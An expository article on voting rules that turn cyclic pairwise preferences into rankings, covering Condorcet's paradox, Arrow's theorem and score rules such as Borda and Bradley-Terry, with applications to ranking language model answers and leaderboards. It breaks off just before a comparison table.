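# Voting rules that turn cyclic pairwise preferences into a transitive ranking

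## Pairwise preferences and how they come to form cycles

Social choice theory studies procedures that turn the preferences or judgements of many individuals into one collective result. Many of these procedures start from pairwise comparisons, which count how many voters prefer each option in a pair. The majorities can form a cycle, with one preferring option A to option B, another preferring B to C, and a third preferring C to A. The counts alone then don't rank the options from best to worst. A ranking rule takes the counts, or the ballots behind them, and always returns an ordering of all the options, even when there is a cycle. Voting theorists have proposed many such rules since the eighteenth century, and different rules can return different orderings from the same cyclic counts. Researchers have since applied these rules to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because a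 model's answers to many pairwise questions can also form cycles.

### Preferences, rankings and cycles

A preference relation records which options a chooser prefers to which others. It is complete if, for every pair of options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who can compare tea with coffee, coffee with water and tea with water has complete preferences over the three drinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) gives an example of incomplete preferences, in which someone may have no answer when asked whether it would be worse to lose the Giza pyramids or the giant panda as a species. An experimenter who accepts only "the first" or "the second" as a reply gets complete data even from a respondent who cannot compare some of the options.

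A preference relation is transitive if A over B and B over C always imply A over C. For example, if tea is preferred to coffee and coffee to water, then tea must be preferred to water. Preferences that are complete, transitive and without indifference form a ranking, a list from first to last. A cycle is a chain of pairwise preferences that returns to its start, such as tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea.

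As the number of options grows, rankings make up a smaller share of the possible patterns of pairwise answers. Three options make three pairs, and two possible answers per pair make eight patterns. Six of the eight are rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. With four options, 24 of the 64 patterns are rankings. With ten, only about one pattern in ten million is. People don't answer at random, but because rankings are such a small share of the patterns, a few stray answers are enough to create a cycle in a long list of pairwise answers.

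A single careful person can have cyclic preferences. The encyclopedia entry retells an example by Schumm about three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and she likes the other colours equally. She prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue one. The example requires her indifference to be intransitive, which is familiar when differences are small. She finds the red ball in box 3 as nice as the red balls in boxes 1 and 2, although she can tell those two apart.

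### Margins and majorities

In a group, the margin of A over B is the number of choices for A minus the number for B. If five people prefer tea to coffee and four prefer coffee, the margin of tea over coffee is 1 and that of coffee over tea is −1. The majority relation holds from A to B when A's margin over B is positive, so here it holds from tea to coffee. When no pair is tied, the majority relation is a tournament, which is a set of options in which every pair has exactly one winner. The name comes from sport. If three teams all play each other and no game ends in a tie, the results form a tournament, which can be drawn as three dots joined by three arrows.

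An option that beats every other option head to head is a Condorcet winner. If tea beats both coffee and water, tea is the Condorcet winner, regardless of how coffee fares against water. An election can have at most one Condorcet winner, and political elections nearly always have one. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, knew of only two exceptions among more than 300 American elections with ranked ballots.

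### Condorcet's paradox

The term honours Nicolas de Condorcet, who advocated voting by pairwise majority in 1785 and described its main defect in the same essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates his paradox with three equal groups of voters, but it can also occur with just three voters. In the example here, their ballots are ABC, BCA and CAB, each ordered from best to worst. In the table, +1 marks a ballot that ranks the pair in the order shown, and −1 marks a ballot that ranks it in reverse.

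| Ballot | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| BCA | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| CAB | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. The majority relation is a cycle even though all three ballots are transitive. A transitive ballot can agree with two of the three steps in the cycle but not all three, so every row contains one −1. Each voter's −1 is in a different column, so each step keeps a majority. Counting pair by pair discards the information about which votes came from the same ballot, so it doesn't preserve the ballots' transitivity.

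### Every pattern is possible

Condorcet's circle is one of many patterns that pairwise majorities can form. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that voters with transitive preferences can produce any pattern of pairwise majorities.

The proof constructs the desired pattern one pair at a time. For example, with four options, two voters with the ballots ABCD and DCAB make A beat B. Both rank A above B, and they disagree on every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. Adding two such voters for each pair in the pattern gives every pair the intended winner with a margin of 2. This takes *n*(*n* − 1) voters for *n* options, or 12 for four options.

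Later work greatly reduced the number of voters needed to produce any tournament on *n* options. According to *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026), Stearns showed in 1959 that *n* + 2 voters suffice, and a 1964 result by Erdős and Moser, together with a lower bound from Stearns, established that the number needed grows as *n* divided by the logarithm of *n*. The 2026 paper adds that five voters can produce every tournament on eleven options, and gives an example of a tournament on 43 options that five voters cannot produce. A small group of voters, each with consistent preferences, can therefore produce almost any pattern of majority preferences likely to arise in practice.

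Debord (1987), in *Caractérisation des matrices des préférences nettes et méthodes d'agrégation associées*, extended McGarvey's theorem from who beats whom to the size of the victories. Any table of margins can arise from transitive ballots, provided that the margins are all even or all odd. This condition is necessary when voters submit rankings without ties, because a voter who changes sides on a pair moves its margin by 2, so every margin is odd or even according to whether the number of voters is odd or even.

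Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022) review the construction in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*. For even margins, it repeats McGarvey's method, so a margin of 10 takes five of the cancelling pairs of ballots. For odd margins, one first sets aside a single ballot and subtracts its effect from the table, which leaves only even margins. One then produces these with McGarvey's method and adds the ballot back.

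Voters with transitive preferences can produce any table of margins. A cycle in the group's majorities is therefore no evidence that any member is confused, and a ranking rule has to handle every table.

### Rules that return a ranking and rules that return a winner

Much of the literature on cycles concerns elections to a single office, where the order of the losers does not matter. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, a 2025 paper on choosing between voting rules, follows standard usage in calling a rule that outputs a set of winners a social choice function and one that outputs a set of rankings a social preference function. Both output sets because ties are possible. Arrow, whose impossibility theorem limits what any ranking rule can achieve, used the term social welfare function for procedures that return collective preferences over all the options.

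Holliday's 2025 proposal for elections with four finalists picks a winner but does not rank the other three. It elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins and breaks ties by choosing the tied candidate with the smallest head-to-head loss. *p-Orderings* (Aazami and Bray, 2025) describes a method that ranks all the candidates. The method chooses an ordering that keeps the margins of the head-to-head results it contradicts as small as possible, by a chosen measure of size.

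Holliday and colleagues point out that with Condorcet's three ballots, a method that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must declare a three-way tie, since the candidates differ only in name. Such a tie is transitive but useless as a ranking. Unequal margins give a rule more to work with. Holliday and colleagues describe an example with nine voters, two of whom rank the candidates BAC, three ACB and four CBA. C beats B by 5 votes, B beats A by 3, and A beats C by 1, so the majority preferences again form a cycle.

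### One language model as an electorate

A language model usually samples its answers at random, so it may answer the same question differently if asked twice. Asking it many times which of two options is better, and counting each answer as one vote, gives a margin for that pair. Doing this for every pair gives the same kind of table of margins as an election, using only one model.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gathered such votes from seven models. They asked about every pair in four wordings and both option orders, and repeated each of these eight conditions several times. In one task, which asks which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026),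 in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, used the probability that a model assigns to each of the two permitted answers instead of sampling. These probabilities correspond to the vote shares that unlimited sampling would give.

Chawla and colleagues explain the cycles much as Condorcet would have. They describe the model as a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of perspectives that each have a transitive ranking, and any given answer comes from one of these perspectives. They base this on how a model is trained, first on text by millions of authors with incompatible values and then on feedback from many annotators. They claim only that the model behaves as if it worked this way, and leave its internal mechanism open.

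Sampled answers are only loosely comparable to voters. A person who fills in a ballot ranks all the options at once, so her votes on the different pairs are consistent with one another. A sampled answer covers one pair and is not constrained by the answers about other pairs, so the votes need not come from transitive ballots. A model that compared each pair on a different feature, as in Schumm's example of the ornament boxes, could give the same three circular answers on every run. The cycle would then be unanimous, which is impossible when every voter's preferences are transitive.

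This difference shows up in the vote shares. A transitive ballot can agree with at most two steps of a three-step cycle, so if every ballot is transitive, the shares around the cycle add up to at most 2. Condorcet's ballots give three shares of two thirds, which add up to exactly 2, while the shares in the unanimous cycle add up to 3. Song and colleagues write this limit as P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1. They note that for up to five options, any choice probabilities that meet this condition for every triple can come from a mixture of transitive rankings.

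Noise can also produce cycles, but only in limited cases. Suppose that each option has a single fixed quality and that every judgement adds a random error to it. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, show that if the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for all options, the better option in every pair wins more than half the time, so the underlying probabilities contain no cycle. A small sample can still contain a cycle by chance when two options are close in quality.

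Errors of unequal spread can produce cycles, as Efron's dice show. These are four dice with unusual numbers on their faces, where A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability two thirds. Each throw of all four dice is in effect a ballot that ranks them in a transitive order. The cycle appears only when someone counts the wins for each pair over many throws.

The mathematician Gil Kalai asked, in essence, whether the range of possible majority patterns is narrower when the votes do not come from transitive ballots. *What majority decisions are possible* answers this question for any set of voting patterns, cyclic ones included, that treats the options symmetrically. Majorities of voters with these patterns can still produce every tournament, unless each option wins exactly half of its comparisons in every pattern in the set.

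### The four-option example

Aazami and Bray illustrate their rules with a four-candidate election whose six pairwise margins are 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The same margins could arise if someone asked a language model to choose between each pair of four options 21 times, for a total of 126 questions.

| Result | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 16 to 5 | 11 |
| C over D | 15 to 6 | 9 |
| D over A | 14 to 7 | 7 |
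| B over C | 13 to 8 | 5 |
| B over D | 12 to 9 | 3 |
| A over B | 11 to 10 | 1 |

No two options tie, so the majority relation is a tournament. It has no Condorcet winner because every option loses at least once. A loses to D, B loses to A, and C and D lose twice each. The tournament contains three cycles, which are A > C > D > A, A > B > D > A, and A > B > C > D > A, where ">" means "beats". All three include D's victory over A, so the triples A-B-C and B-C-D contain no cycles.

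All six margins are odd, so by Debord's theorem some group of voters with transitive ballots would produce them. His construction needs 33 voters, but 27 are enough: ten with the ballot ABCD, five with CDBA, three each with CBDA, DBAC and DACB, two with BDAC and one with DABC. No smaller group can produce these margins, because the margins around the cycle A-C-D add up to 27 and a transitive ballot contributes at most 1 to that sum.

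The model gave only 21 answers per pair. The winning sides in the A-C-D cycle received 16 + 15 + 14 = 45 votes, but 21 transitive ballots could have supplied at most 42, so no set of 21 consistent voters could have produced the table. The three extra votes could easily be due to chance if each answer was drawn separately from a mixture of transitive rankings, since the standard deviation of such a total is about 3.6 votes. A ranking rule that uses only margins returns the same result for the model as for the 27 voters.

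## What a guaranteed transitive ranking must give up

The majorities in the four-option example run in circles, yet a ranking rule still has to put A, B, C and D in order. Voting theorists have found four main ways to guarantee an order for any table of margins:

- Give each option a number and sort. The numbers can tie but cannot form a cycle. Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins, and Borda's rule, which adds up votes, work this way.
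- Search all the possible rankings and return the one that fits the margins best, as Kemeny's rule does.
- Accept the pairwise results one at a time, and refuse any result that would close a cycle with those already accepted. Ranked pairs does this, starting with the largest margin.
- Replace the direct comparison of two options with a derived relation that is provably transitive. Schulze's rule compares the chains of victories that lead from each option to the other.

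### Why some majority has to lose

When pairwise majorities form a cycle, no ranking can agree with the outcomes of all the pairwise elections (Conitzer, 2014, *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*). In the four-option example, A beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Whichever of these three options a rule ranks highest has lost to one of the other two, so the ranking contradicts that majority. The same argument works for a cycle of any length, because every option in a cycle has lost to another option in it. In the example, the ranking ABCD contradicts the fewest majorities possible, reversing only D's victory over A and agreeing with the other five results.

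Ignoring the majority doesn't prevent cycles if a rule still judges each pair only by the votes on that pair. Condorcet's ballots ABC, BCA and CAB give two-to-one votes for A over B, B over C and C over A. A rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must decide these three pairs the same way. Favoring the larger side produces the cycle A > B > C > A, and favoring the smaller side reverses it.

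The only other possible result is a tie. A rule that treats every two-to-one vote as a tie fails on the ballots ABC, ACB and BAC. A ties with B and B ties with C, so a transitive ranking must also tie A with C, but all three voters prefer A to C. So with three voters, no rule can judge each pair separately, treat voters and options alike, respect unanimous preferences and always return a transitive ranking.

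### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1951. He did not require a rule to treat all options alike, and he replaced the requirement that it treat all voters equally with a much weaker one, that no single voter dictate the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states five conditions for a fixed set of options and a finite number of voters.

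| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule accepts every combination of ballots, where a ballot is any ranking of the options, with or without ties. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle. |
| Weak Pareto | If every voter strictly prefers X to Y, the result has X above Y. |
| Non-dictatorship | No voter is such that the result has X above Y whenever that voter strictly prefers X to Y, whatever the others submit. |
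| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If every voter has the same preference between X and Y in two sets of ballots, the two results order X and Y the same way. |

The theorem says that with three or more options, no rule satisfies all five. Pairwise majority voting satisfies every condition except social ordering.

One common proof uses decisive groups of voters. A group is decisive if, for every pair of options X and Y, the result ranks X above Y whenever all the group's members prefer X to Y. By weak Pareto, the group of all voters is decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step leads to a decisive group of one, and that voter is a dictator.

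To find the smaller group, divide a decisive group into two parts. Suppose the first part votes ABC, the second CAB, and everyone outside the group BCA, as in Condorcet's example. The whole decisive group prefers A to B, so the result ranks A above B. If the result also ranks A above C, the first part has prevailed on that pair against everyone else. Otherwise, C is level with or above A, so C must be above B by transitivity. Only the second part prefers C to B, so it has prevailed on that pair. By independence, whichever part prevailed will prevail on the same pair whenever all other voters oppose it, regardless of how anyone ranks the third option.

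A group with this power over one pair has it over every pair. Suppose a group can put A above C against everyone else. Let its members vote ACB, and let the other voters place C above both A and B. The result has A above C because the group prevails on that pair, and C above B because all voters agree, so by transitivity it has A above B. The other voters may rank A and B however they like, and by independence the position of C does not affect the ranking of A and B, so the group always prevails on A against B. Similar steps extend its power to every other pair, which makes it decisive.

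Independence is much of the reason cycles arise. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, describe an independent rule as a collection of separate functions, one for each pair of options. Nothing coordinates their outputs. They prove that if such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions except transitivity, some set of ballots produces a cycle through all the options, so none comes first.

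A newer proof, in *Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio 2026), covers rules whose ballots and results contain no ties. One step of the proof implies that a rule satisfying unanimity and independence must always return a ranking that some voter submitted, so it cannot return a compromise that differs from every ballot.

Suppose the rule returns ABCD although nobody voted for it. Every voter then disagrees with the result on at least one pair of neighbours. A voter with the ballot BADC, for instance, disagrees on A against B and on C against D. Cutting ABCD at those two places into A, BC and D, and reversing the order of the pieces, gives DBCA, which expresses the same preferences as BADC on the three pairs of neighbours in ABCD. If every voter's ballot changes in this way, independence keeps A above B, B above C and C above D, so the rule still returns ABCD. But every new ballot has D above A,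 so the result now contradicts a unanimous preference.

Weakening transitivity so that it applies only to strict preferences gains little. A could then tie with B, and B with C, without A tying with C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard showed that Arrow's remaining conditions would then permit only oligarchies. The members of an oligarchy prevail when they all agree, and each can block any result that goes against their strict preference.

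### The conflict in published rankings

Researchers who rank language models by several measures also face the choice between cycles and violations of independence. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats each measure as a voter. It uses data from HELM MMLU, which records the accuracy and efficiency of 23 models on exam questions in 57 subjects. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of three measures. A search over sets of three measures found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

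Averaging each model's ranks across the measures removes the cycles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. On world history questions, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth and GPT-3.5 from fifth to fourth, although neither model's scores had changed. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 subjects.

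The conflict does not arise in data without cycles. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line and every voter likes them less the further they lie from a favourite in either direction. An example is people who care only about the temperature of their porridge. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences along the same line always produce a transitive majority relation. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them the rankings were single-peaked in every subject. Pairwise majority voting is enough in those cases.

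### When the votes are samples from one model

Arrow's theorem assumes that each voter submits a ranking, but its impossibility result also holds when ballots may contain cycles. Such ballots can arise when an experimenter asks a language model about every pair 21 times and treats each round of answers as a ballot. A rule that always produces a transitive ranking from these ballots cannot simultaneously treat all rounds alike, respect unanimity and satisfy independence. If it did, it would also meet those conditions whenever every round happened to be transitive, which Arrow's theorem rules out.

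Cyclic rounds also create a conflict that cannot arise with Arrow's voters, whose preferences are transitive. If every round contains the same cycle, a rule that respects unanimity must reproduce that cycle, which no transitive ranking can do, even if the rule gives up independence. A ranking rule can therefore guarantee weak Pareto only when the individual ballots are transitive.

Giving up non-dictatorship would make little sense here, since a dictatorial rule would copy one round, say the seventh, and discard the other twenty. Ranking rules usually violate independence instead, including Copeland's, Borda's, Kemeny's and Schulze's rules and ranked pairs.

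One could object that a single mind does not need a rule that handles every possible combination of ballots. Kenneth May argued in 1954 that a person's choices can cycle because they compare options by several criteria and prefer whichever is better on most of them. May treated the criteria as voters and concluded from Arrow's theorem that such cycles are to be expected. The philosopher Susan Hurley replied, in a discussion of moral values, that a criterion can rank given options in only one way, whereas a voter can change their mind. On this view, a rule for weighing criteria need not handle every combination of rankings.

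Her point might apply to a model whose answers come from a fixed set of perspectives. But an experimenter normally chooses a ranking rule before seeing the answers, and may use it on many models and lists of options. Similarly, Arrow defended unrestricted domain because he wanted a rule that required no prior knowledge of people's tastes.

Collecting grades instead of comparisons can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result. With an odd number of voters, ranking options by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a closely related impossibility holds if voters may have very different thresholds for awarding the same grade. A model's pairwise choices don't show whether it grades consistently from one sample to the next, so this has to be tested separately.

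### Properties for comparing rules

No rule has every desirable property, so voting theorists compare rules by which properties they have. Each test below describes a situation or a change and what a rule must then do.

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Pareto | Every voter prefers X to Y. X must rank above Y. |
| Anonymity | Two voters exchange ballots. The ranking must stay the same. |
| Neutrality | Two options exchange names on every ballot. They must exchange places in the ranking, and nothing else may change. |
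| Condorcet consistency | One option beats every other head to head. It must come first. |
| Monotonicity | A voter moves X up and changes nothing else. X must not fall in the ranking. |
| Independence of clones | A clone of X joins the list. The same option must come first as before, except that the clone may take X's place. |
| Local independence | The first or the last option drops out. The rest must keep their order. |
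| Reinforcement | Two groups separately yield the same ranking. Together they must yield it too. |

*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) uses a stronger form of monotonicity, which also requires that if X and Y are tied and a single voter raises X above Y, the tie breaks in X's favour. Condorcet consistency places no constraint on the four-option example because it has no Condorcet winner.

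Clones are options that every voter ranks next to one another, so they have equal margins against every third option. Sampled answers to separate pairs don't include full rankings, but an experimenter can still look for options with near-equal margins against every third option. Two wordings of the same outcome would be likely clones. A rule that fails the clone test could change which outcome comes first just because another outcome is listed twice.

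*Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) defines local independence as the requirement that any options in consecutive places in the ranking keep their order when the rule is applied to those options alone. The test in the table, from Electowiki's *Local independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is equivalent because removing options one at a time from either end of the ranking can isolate any consecutive group.

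Young illustrates reinforcement with the two chambers of the US Congress. If a rule ranks three proposals ABC in both the House and the Senate, pooling the two chambers' votes should also give ABC. The two groups could also be two batches of a language model's answers. If the rule fails this test, an experimenter might get the same ranking from each batch but a different one from the combined data.

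### Does full independence ask too much?

Critics of Arrow's condition argue that votes on other pairs can be evidence about the pair in question. Young adapts an example from Condorcet to 60 voters comparing three policies for reducing crime: more police, longer prison sentences and training for ex-convicts. Police beats prison by 33 to 27, prison beats training by 42 to 18, and training beats police by 35 to 25.

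Suppose that one ranking of the policies is correct and that voters judge each pair independently, all with the same chance, above one half, of being right. The ranking most likely to produce these votes is prison, training, police. It agrees with 104 of the 180 individual judgements, while police, prison, training agrees with 100. If each judgement has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the votes are about five times as probable under the first ranking as under the second. The first ranking reverses the majority for police over prison, but it keeps the two larger majorities, for prison over training and for training over police.

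Maskin bases a similar argument on strength of preference. A voter who ranks a third option between X and Y probably sees a larger gap between them than a voter who ranks X and Y side by side. Maskin proves that this holds on average if an observer has no reason to distinguish the three options before seeing the ballot. Under full independence, a rule cannot use this information. Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, under which the order of X and Y may also depend on how many options each voter places between them. Answers to separate pairwise questions don't directly give that number, so this argument is less useful to an experimenter who has only sampled choices.

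The main defence of independence is that without it, a result can depend on who else is running. Maskin's example uses three candidates from the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty per cent of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio; 25 per cent rank Rubio first, then Kasich, then Trump; and 35 per cent rank Kasich first, then Trump, then Rubio. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins, although 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved Kasich to the top of their ballots, Kasich would win, although no voter would have changed their preference between Kasich and Trump. Maskin replies that the weaker condition also prevents such spoilers, so preventing them does not require full independence.

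A rule that prevents that kind of spoiler can still let the list of options affect the result in other ways. In the four-option example, Kemeny's rule returns ABCD. If the experimenter leaves out C, the remaining results are A over B by 1, B over D by 3 and D over A by 7. The rule then reverses the weakest of these and returns BDA. A falls from first place to last, although every answer about A, B and D is the same. Local independence permits this because C was neither first nor last.

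The evidence argument gives a reason for the change. If the options have a true order, A's win over C by 11 and C's win over D by 9 are good grounds for doubting D's win over A by 7. The argument is only as strong as the assumption of a true order. If the model's answers instead reflect several perspectives with conflicting values, C's results are no longer evidence of a mistake about A and D. The ranking is then a compromise that depends partly on which options the experimenter chose.

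## Rules that sort the options by a score

The simplest ranking rules give each option a score and sort by it. The scores cannot form a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. These rules differ only in how they compute the score.

In the formulas below, *w*(X, Y) is the number of times X was chosen over Y, *n*(X, Y) is the number of times the two were compared, and *m*(X, Y) is X's margin over Y.

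### Wins, margins and worst defeats

Copeland's rule counts the options that X beats, with half a point for a tie:

Copeland(X) = number of options Y with *m*(X, Y) > 0, plus ½ for each Y with *m*(X, Y) = 0

The mathematician Arthur Copeland proposed this method in 1951, independently of Ramon Llull, who described a similar one in 1299. It treats a win by 1 vote the same as a win by 11.

Borda's rule, from the late eighteenth century, takes the size of each win into account by adding up the margins:

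Borda(X) = sum of *m*(X, Y) over all other options Y

Borda's rule is usually applied to ranked ballots. An option gets one point for every option below it on each ballot, so its total is the number of pairwise votes it wins. When every pair has the same number of votes, sorting by points, win rate or the sum of margins gives the same order, so an experimenter can apply the rule to sampled pairwise answers without ballots.

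Minimax looks only at an option's heaviest loss, and the smallest score comes first:

Minimax(X) = largest value of *m*(Y, X) over all other options Y

The table applies the three rules to the four-option example, in which each option takes part in 63 comparisons.

| Option | Copeland | Borda | Win rate | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 11 + 1 − 7 = 5 | 34/63 = 54.0% | 7 |
| B | 2 | 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 | 35/63 = 55.6% | 1 |
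| C | 1 | 9 − 11 − 5 = −7 | 28/63 = 44.4% | 11 |
| D | 1 | 7 − 9 − 3 = −5 | 29/63 = 46.0% | 9 |

Copeland's rule ties A with B and C with D. Borda's rule and minimax both return BADC, which contradicts three of the six majorities: A over B by 1, D over A by 7 and C over D by 9. The ranking ABCD contradicts only the majority for D over A.

Borda's rule ranks D above C because D did better against A and B. D's margins against those two add up to 4 and C's to −16, a gap of 20. C's win over D, the second-largest margin in the table, adds 9 to C's score and takes 9 from D's. That closes the gap by 18, so D stays ahead by 2.

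If no pair is tied but the majorities contain a cycle, Copeland's rule always gives at least two options the same number of wins. For *n* options to have *n* different numbers of wins, those numbers must be *n* − 1, *n* − 2 and so on down to 0. The first option then beats all the others, the second beats all but the first, and so on, so the majority relation is already a ranking and has no cycle. Asking more questions can break the tie only if the new answers change who wins a pair.

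### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model treats the answers as noisy evidence of how strong each option is. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each option has a positive strength *π*, and the probability that X beats Y is

P(X, Y) = *π*(X) / (*π*(X) + *π*(Y))

In the Bradley-Terry model, an option twice as strong as another beats it two times out of three. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe one derivation of the model from the assumption that odds multiply along a chain. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, they must be 6 to 1 for A over C. The model's probabilities therefore cannot form a cycle, and under the model any cycle in the data is due to chance.

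Fitting the model by maximum likelihood means choosing the strengths that make the observed answers most probable. With *λ* = log *π*, the quantity to maximise is the sum, over all pairs, of

*w*(X, Y) log P(X, Y) + *w*(Y, X) log P(Y, X)

Raising *λ*(X) slightly changes log P(X, Y) at the rate P(Y, X) and log P(Y, X) at the rate −P(X, Y). Setting the total rate of change to zero gives one equation for each option:

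sum of *w*(X, Y) over Y = sum of *n*(X, Y) P(X, Y) over Y

The left side is the number of comparisons X won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the fitted model. The best fit makes the two equal for every option.

When every pair has the same number of comparisons, *n*, Bradley-Terry ranks the options by win rate, exactly as Borda's rule does. Suppose X has a greater fitted strength than Y. Then X has a better chance than Y against every third option, and a better than even chance against Y itself, so X's expected total of wins is larger. By these equations, each option's expected total equals its observed total, so X's observed total is larger too. Likewise, options with equal strengths have equal totals.

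The result does not depend on the model being true. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a version of it for chatbot training, in which developers fit a Bradley-Terry model to people's choices between answers. They assumed unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. They studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects the choices but is missing from the data, such as who made each choice. When people disagree, the fitted model combines their preferences by Borda's rule, even if the developers didn't intend that.

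A short loop computes the strengths, and *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) applies it to pairwise preferences between research proposals. All strengths start equal. Each pass replaces the strength of each option X with X's number of wins divided by the sum, over each opponent Y, of *n*(X, Y) / (*π*(X) + *π*(Y)), then rescales all the strengths. The loop stops when the strengths barely change from one pass to the next. In the four-option example, with strengths scaled to average 1, the first pass gives B 1.11, A 1.08, D 0.92 and C 0.89. The final values are 1.17, 1.12, 0.88 and 0.84, so the ranking is again BADC.

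Sometimes no finite solution exists. If a language model always chooses X over every other option, a greater strength for X always fits the answers better, so the estimate grows without limit. The same happens if the options can be split into two groups where no member of the second ever beats a member of the first. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a procedure based on graph theory for analysing such data. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead add a penalty for extreme strengths, which guarantees a unique solution and keeps the order of the win rates.

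### When some pairs have more comparisons than others

When some pairs are compared more often than others, an option's win rate depends partly on which opponents it faced. Suppose A wins 12 of 20 comparisons with B, B wins 64 of 80 with C, and nobody compares A with C. B has won 72 per cent of its comparisons and A 60 per cent, so the win rate puts B first. But B's win rate is high because most of its comparisons were with C, a weaker option. Bradley-Terry corrects for this and puts A first, with strengths of 6, 4 and 1 for A, B and C, which reproduce both results exactly.

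The correction depends on how well the choice probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry model. If they fit it exactly, extra comparisons of one pair only make the estimates more precise. If they contain a cycle, extra comparisons can change the ranking, because the fit gives more weight to pairs with more answers. Suppose the experimenter in the four-option example asks about C and D 42 times instead of 21, and C wins by 30 to 12, the same share as before. The Bradley-Terry ranking changes from BADC to BACD, although the language model's tendencies are the same.

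Reweighting the comparisons can remove this effect. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous language models. The site compares similar models more often because those pairs are harder to separate. When fitting Bradley-Terry, it divides each vote's weight by the probability of selecting that pair, so that every pair counts equally. By the result above, its ranking approximates the order of the models' average win rates against all the others.

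*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the two orders differ. In a controlled dataset of 11 models with 501 to 529 comparisons each, the rank correlation between Bradley-Terry and the win rate was 0.98, where 1 means the same order. In data from Chatbot Arena, where the number of comparisons per model ranged from 954 to 30,416, it was 0.91.

### Thurstone, Elo and Rank Centrality

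Louis Thurstone's model of 1927 also gives each option a latent strength. In each comparison, a separate Gaussian error is added to each strength, and the option with the higher total wins. Replacing the Gaussian with a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on one side, gives the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues report a psychological interpretation in which the error is roughly Gaussian if a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, but often has the Gumbel form if it is the largest of them. The two models usually fit data about equally well, but only in Bradley-Terry do the win totals contain all the information in the data about the strengths. Thurstone's model may therefore rank the options differently from their win rates, even on balanced data.

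Elo ratings, which the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960, use the Bradley-Terry formula on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Instead of fitting all the results together, the system updates the ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + *k* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the probability of winning, calculated from the current ratings. A player who beats an equally rated opponent gains *k*/2 points, and one who beats a much lower-rated opponent gains almost nothing.

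Recent games influence an Elo rating most, which suits chess players because their skill changes. The skill of a language model with fixed weights doesn't change, so the order of its answers is arbitrary, but it still affects the ratings. Daynauth and colleagues tried to remove this effect by rerunning Elo on 10,000 random orderings of the same data. When they repeated the procedure, two of the models changed rank. Elo predicted unseen results on the Chatbot Arena data better than Bradley-Terry did, but they advise against using it to rank language models because it is so unstable. Chatbot Arena began with Elo and switched to Bradley-Terry for better statistical estimates.

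Rank Centrality scores each option by the long-run share of time a random walker spends at it. At each step, the walker picks a random opponent of the current option and moves to it with a probability equal to the share of their comparisons that the opponent won. The scores are proportional to the Bradley-Terry strengths if that model holds exactly. In the four-option example, they give the ranking BADC.

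### What the score rules give up

All these rules treat voters alike and options alike. The table compares them on the other properties, assuming every pair of options has the same number of comparisons.

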